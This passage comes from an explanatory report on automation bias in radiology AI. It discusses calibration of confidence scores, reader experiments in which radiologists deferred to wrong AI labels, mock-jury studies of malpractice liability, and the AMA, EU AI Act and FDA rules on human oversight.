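| Cases the radiologist gets right among the other 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Total right | 920 | 840 |

The radiologist and the AI together do better than the AI alone with the calibrated label, but slightly worse with the overconfident label, because it does not identify the cases where the radiologist should take over. Calibration is not enough, because a system that gave every answer a confidence of 85% would also be calibrated but would not help her choose which answers to check.

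A score can also lose its calibration when a hospital uses it on a different population. Suppose a finding scores 80% in a test set where half of the women have cancer, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. In a screening population where 1% have cancer, the same finding implies a probability of only about 4%. A radiologist who still sees "80%" will greatly overestimate the risk.

A high area under the curve does not guarantee calibration, because it depends only on how well the system ranks patients. *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT* describes a model with an area under the curve of 0.91 to 0.96, but its predicted probabilities matched the outcomes imperfectly. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.16, where 0 is perfect. Two radiologists saw signs of heart failure in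 about a quarter of the patients, so giving every patient a probability of 26% would score about 0.19.

Poor calibration matters because readers pay attention to these scores. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that a heatmap alone did not improve accuracy, while a heatmap with a certainty level improved it by 2.8%. The AI's certainty most strongly influenced whether radiologists changed their diagnosis. If an AI is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, like the bone X-ray system that gave a wrong answer with 99.3% confidence, the same display could lead readers to accept its errors.

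Even a meaningless confidence score may change how people use an explanation. In the experiment with boxes and examples, the AI's stated confidence was a random number from 65% to 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologist doctors only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low.

### Telling readers when to ignore the AI

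An AI system can sort its output into categories with recommended actions instead of showing a percentage. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography framework that Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. Cases with a reliable positive AI prediction go in the rule-in zone, and cases with a reliable negative prediction go in the rule-out zone. For cases in the uncertain zone, the framework advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement.

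| | With the framework | With standard AI | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 94.6% | 71.1% | 66.4% |

Negative predictive value is the share of cases read as normal that are free of cancer. Hall gives the framework's sensitivity as 95% in the text but 93% in the summary. Either figure would be a large improvement, but specificity, positive predictive value and the area under the curve did not differ significantly from unaided reading. Radiologists may therefore have become more willing to call a mammogram suspicious rather than better at recognising cancer. Such a shift should also lower specificity, but a small study could miss the drop. Bahl says larger reader studies are needed.

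The cases were also very different from those in ordinary screening. When radiologists read alone, about a third of the mammograms they considered normal showed cancer, compared with 0.2% of the women not recalled in the English data. The results do not separate the wrong predictions that the framework labelled reliable. Those could be the most dangerous, because the label gives radiologists a reason not to check them.

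Another approach uses the model's uncertainty to decide who reads the case. RSNA describes a mammography model that estimates both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty. The AI decides alone when it is certain, and radiologists read the remaining examinations. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists would read 61.9% of examinations. The recall rate would be 23.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 with standard double reading, and both methods would find 6.6 cancers per 1,000.

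The model's area under the curve was 0.96 when its uncertainty was low and 0.87 when it was high, so its uncertainty estimate identified harder cases. But radiologists also made more errors on those cases, which limits how much they can help. A radiologist would not see the low-uncertainty examinations, which the AI would decide alone, so nobody could correct its mistakes on them.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses mathematical models and mammography data to show that an AI that rules cases in or out can improve on a radiologist's performance even when it is no better than the radiologist overall. The improvement is possible because the AI acts only on its highest or lowest scores and makes different errors from the radiologist. These projections cannot show how radiologists would respond to the remaining cases.

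### Boxes, and whether the AI result stays on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues tested whether radiologists treat wrong AI output differently when it will remain in the patient's file (*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, 2023). Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had suspected the experiment's purpose.

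The first session had no AI. In the others, each X-ray carried the label "normal" or "abnormal", supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by a researcher. The label was wrong for four X-rays with cancer and eight without. The researchers said they would save the AI results in two sessions and delete them in one. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled "abnormal".

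| | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "normal" | False alarms when the label was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels led to many more errors in every session with AI. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed the result would be deleted than when they believed it would be kept (p = 0.03). They also missed fewer cancers, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when there will be a record of the disagreement.

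Boxes reduced the number of missed cancers (p = 0.04), even though the missed cancers had no boxes. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on other X-rays, leaving radiologists more attention for those labelled "normal". But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have helped. The paper's key points also list fewer false alarms as a benefit of boxes, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19).

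These comparisons involve very few readings. Each session had 20 readings of cancers with the wrong label, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% is a difference of two or three readings. The difference in false alarms between kept and deleted results is about two readings out of 40. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and that no patient or lawyer would see their answers.

Hospitals already have to decide which AI output to keep. Diagnostic Imaging's *Saving AI Output from Mammography Exams Without Causing Unnecessary Patient Worry* (2026) introduces a podcast in which Bahl discusses the options. Deleting the output might make radiologists more independent, but the hospital would lose the record it needs to learn from their disagreements with the AI. A hospital could keep a separate record for quality control, though radiologists who knew about it might behave as if the result were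 still on file.

### Tutorials and attitudes

General teaching about AI has had little measurable effect on how clinicians use it. In the second part of their study, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed one group of radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, a second group a video about its weaknesses, and a third group a video about both. A fourth group saw no video. The groups did not differ significantly in their errors, but each group was small.

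General scepticism may be the wrong goal anyway. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI's suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* tested different introductory tutorials and types of AI output for lung nodules on CT. After seeing the AI's results, radiologists changed the nodules they had reported in 27 of 140 assessments, their estimate of the cancer risk in 32, and their advice on follow-up in 12. Neither the tutorial nor the type of output had a significant effect on these changes. However, counting changes could miss a benefit, because a good tutorial might make more of them correct without altering their number.

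Longer preparation does not guarantee good use of AI either. Wrong advice misled the AI-trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, and the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues combined evidence poorly even after examining the AI's output for 50 example patients. Neither experiment compared people with and without this preparation, so it may still have helped.

### Practice on errors and feedback from real cases

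Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, recommend targeted training, standardised ways of reading and explainable AI, but these recommendations are not trial results. The case for the more specific measures below also rests mainly on the mistakes readers made in experiments.

One form of training is practice on cases that the AI is known to get wrong. Software misses some kinds of tumour far more often than others, as CAD did with difficult cancers, so this practice could teach radiologists which kinds to check most carefully.

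The practice cases need to include correct output as well as errors, or the clinician may learn to reject everything. They also need to come from the software version she uses, because an update can change the errors it makes.

A hospital can also review cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, but if it compares only the final report with the AI's output, it will miss the cases in which the radiologist gave way. Suppose the AI misses ten cancers. A radiologist would find seven of them alone, but after seeing the AI's output she recalls only four of those seven patients for further tests. The final reports show disagreement on those four, but they don't distinguish the three cancers she gave up from the three she would have missed anyway. To identify the three she gave up (the negative consultations), the hospital needs a record of her judgement before she saw the output.

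The feedback also has to include patients whom nobody recalled for further tests, which may mean waiting for later screening rounds. Outcomes alone may not be enough. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians learned the result for each of 60 patients and still believed in meaningless AI labels. A review could make the relevant comparison for clinicians, for example by showing how often the AI was right when they disagreed with it.

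A hospital can avoid the wait by planting test cases in the ordinary worklist, using old mammograms with a known diagnosis and wrong AI output. It then tells the radiologist the answer as soon as she has finished. This measures how much she relies on the AI during normal work and reminds her that it makes mistakes. The hospital has to keep the planted cases out of real patients' records.

Such tests give only a rough measure of one person's performance. If a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and one in 250 is a planted cancer, she sees 20 planted cancers a year. If she misses eight, her true miss rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. More planted cases would give a better estimate, but they would add work and make cancer seem more common than it is, which could change how she reads.

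Another option is cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes the clinician think before accepting an output. Recording a judgement first is one example, with the mixed results already described. Software could also impose a short delay, or require a written reason for either agreeing or disagreeing with the output.

Doing this for every case would add 45 minutes to the day of a Dutch screening radiologist who reads 270 examinations, if each took an extra ten seconds. Asking about a random tenth of them would add less than five minutes, but she could still accept the rest without much thought.

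## How liability and regulation affect deference to AI

A radiologist who disagrees with an AI system has to consider the consequences for herself if she is wrong. Suppose she thinks a brain scan is normal but the AI has flagged a possible bleed. If she overrules the AI and the bleed is real, the patient may suffer brain damage, and the patient's lawyer can point out that she dismissed a correct warning. If she accepts a false flag, the patient has an unnecessary test, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit. When a clinician faces more legal risk from wrongly disagreeing with the AI than from wrongly agreeing with it, deferring is safer for her, even when it is worse for the patient.

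American law mostly leaves the risk with clinicians and hospitals. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers are liable in most states if something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. Contracts can have the same effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

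### Mock jurors and two missed diagnoses

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested the incentive by asking 1,334 adults to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, who suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died.

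The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told its error rates. The table shows how often participants sided with the patient when they were not told the error rates.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
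| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that just over 56% sided with the patient when the brain-bleed case did not mention AI. The radiologist's risk of losing was about 17 percentage points higher after overruling a correct AI, and about six points lower when the AI had made the same mistake. The six-point difference could easily be due to chance.

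These figures suggest that liability pushes radiologists more towards commission errors than omission errors. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a clear reason to act on a doubtful flag. When the AI marks nothing, she has at most a weak legal reason to stop searching, because jurors still sided with the patient half the time when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed.

An AI flag may add only modestly to the legal pressure on a radiologist to order tests. Suppose that every missed bleed led to a trial, and that losing a trial were as bad for her as ordering 100 unnecessary tests. Without AI, fear of lawsuits would already give her reason to order a test whenever the chance of a bleed exceeded about 1 in 56, or 1.8%. If AI flagged a bleed, that threshold would fall to about 1 in 73, or 1.4%. But radiologists may not know these odds, and could easily overestimate the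 legal risk of disagreeing with the AI.

Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that participants who knew the error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. He suggests that people otherwise overestimate AI's accuracy.

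That leniency is reasonable because most flags for a rare condition are false, as with the aneurysm software. A juror who knows this can see why a careful radiologist would overrule many flags and might sometimes be wrong.

### Reading before and after the AI

The same research group then tested whether the order of reading affects blame. In *Nature Health* (March 2026), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 282 adults two versions of the brain-bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan in both, but the radiologist always concluded that there was no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag, while in the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again after seeing the flag.

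AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points, though it could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33. The 53% is close to the 56% in the no-AI version of the earlier experiment, so reading first without AI may remove most of the added liability risk of overruling the AI.

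AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that jurors may reward a deliberate process and regard a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The second part of this explanation fits poorly because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Jurors may simply have thought that a radiologist who looked twice had taken more care. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need a version in which the radiologist read the scan twice with the AI's flag in view.

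The legal benefit does not depend on whether the second reading makes the diagnosis more accurate, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed. A hospital could adopt the procedure to protect its radiologists without benefiting its patients. The recorded first judgement could also work against a radiologist in court. If she noticed a tumour alone and withdrew the finding because the software had marked nothing, the record would show that she had been right and changed her mind.

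Both experiments used short written cases, and participants gave individual verdicts online without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court, so verdicts affect clinicians mainly through what lawyers, insurers and hospitals expect a jury to do. The first experiment included an AI that missed the abnormality, while the second tested only an AI that was right. Neither included a false alarm, so they cannot show how jurors would judge a radiologist whose patient was harmed by a needless biopsy.

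There is little direct evidence that fear of blame changes how radiologists read. The best evidence comes from Bernstein's earlier experiment, in which radiologists raised slightly more false alarms after the AI wrongly labeled a case "abnormal" if they believed the AI result would stay on file. Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-jury studies, says in the Penn State release that this caution leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

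Legal risk could also discourage clinicians from consulting AI at all. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model by Tinglong Dai and colleagues. The model predicts that physicians will use AI too much when they expect it to agree with them, and avoid it in uncertain cases, where it could help most, because rejecting its recommendation would expose them to a lawsuit. In the model, physicians can choose whether to consult the AI, unlike radiologists whose hospitals display its output on every scan.

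### When the patient is harmed after the doctor follows the AI

Whether deference is the safer choice also depends on how people judge a doctor who follows bad advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested these judgments in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

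Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

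| | 1,202 American adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose recommended, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose recommended, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose recommended, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose recommended, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups considered it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was nonstandard, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. These results do not support legal scholars' fear that malpractice law would punish doctors who followed nonstandard AI recommendations.

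A doctor who rejects a standard dose also departs from normal care, which accounts for part of the lower rating. Comparing decisions that led to the same dose removes this effect. Among the Americans, ratings were 0.42 points higher for either dose when the AI had recommended it. Among the German physicians, the AI's recommendation raised the rating of the nonstandard dose by 0.76 points, but the 0.24-point increase for the standard dose was not statistically significant. Participants therefore often judged the same harmful treatment more defensible when an AI had recommended it.

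This is the closest available evidence that following wrong advice is legally safer than acting against it, but it concerns choosing a dose, not reading an image. The differences are less than one point on a seven-point scale, and ratings may not predict verdicts. The researchers also excluded between a third and a half of each group for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

### The proposed liability shield

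The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants to move some of the risk to other parties. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can let a developer pass the cost of a claim to its customer (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). According to Tanner, the AMA's principle is that accountability should fall on whoever can best understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

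In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

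The argument for the shield is strongest where a physician cannot check the output. The AMA's example is a plausible treatment recommendation, based on incomplete laboratory results, that the physician cannot verify. Law professor Nicholson Price goes further in *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). He argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI and that regulation should not depend on them. He cites software that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A radiologist reading one X-ray at a time could hardly discover this fault.

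However, a liability shield could weaken a physician's reason to check output she can verify. In the earlier calculation, a check was worth up to 12 minutes of a doctor's time. If fear of a lawsuit were half of her reason to avoid an error, a shield would reduce that to six minutes, justified by concern for the patient and her own reputation. None of the experiments varied physicians' liability, so it is unknown how much fear of lawsuits contributes to checking.

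Protecting physicians from liability only if they used the product "as intended" could preserve some of their incentive to read carefully. If the instructions require a full reading of the image before the AI's marks appear, a physician who skips it would lose the protection. But a court could seldom tell from a finished report how carefully she had looked.

A shield of this kind could also widen the gap in legal risk between agreeing and disagreeing with an AI. It would protect a physician who followed a wrong output, because the product contributed to the injury, but it might not protect one who overruled a correct output, because the product worked and the error was hers. The mock jurors judged that second decision most harshly. To make the two choices equally safe, a law would also have to protect physicians who record good reasons for disagreeing with an AI.

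The AMA's demand for disclosure could help more with this problem. If developers published false alarm rates, a radiologist's lawyer could present them in court, and the mock-jury results suggest that jurors would then be more forgiving of a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with the AI. Physicians could also use these rates to decide how much weight to give a flag.

To divide responsibility, courts would still have to establish what caused an error. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, notes that this is difficult when nobody can explain an AI's output. A court would also need to know what the radiologist would have concluded without the AI.

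### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic imaging software, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

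These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, and amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Article 14 would probably do little to change the behaviour seen in the experiments if developers met it only with warnings and an override button. Participants could already reject the AI's output, and many did not. Warnings did not stop the medical students in the prescribing experiment from relying on the alerts, and a video about AI's weaknesses made no clear difference to radiologists' errors. The requirement to help users interpret output could do more, for example if it leads developers to show calibrated confidence scores. Article 14 sets no limit on how often users may follow wrong output.

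In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on clinical decision support software. The guidance is for developers and mainly covers which products the agency regulates as medical devices. Under a 2016 law, software can be exempt if it supports a clinician's decision and lets her independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so mammography AI is not exempt.

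*Who Is Accountable When Clinical AI Causes Patient Harm*, an article by the software company SoftwareSeni, explains that the FDA is more likely to regulate a product if its algorithm is opaque, and that it treats time-critical decisions as higher risk. But the agency may choose not to enforce its clearance requirement for some tools that give a single recommendation.

The exemption depends on whether a clinician can review the reasons for an output, but the prescribing experiment showed that people who can check an output often don't. The guidance may lead developers to show more of their software's reasoning, which would help clinicians who check. It does not require clinicians or hospitals to check.

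The FDA is also considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how their systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Monitoring only the software would not detect automation bias, because detecting it also requires a record of what radiologists concluded before they saw the output.
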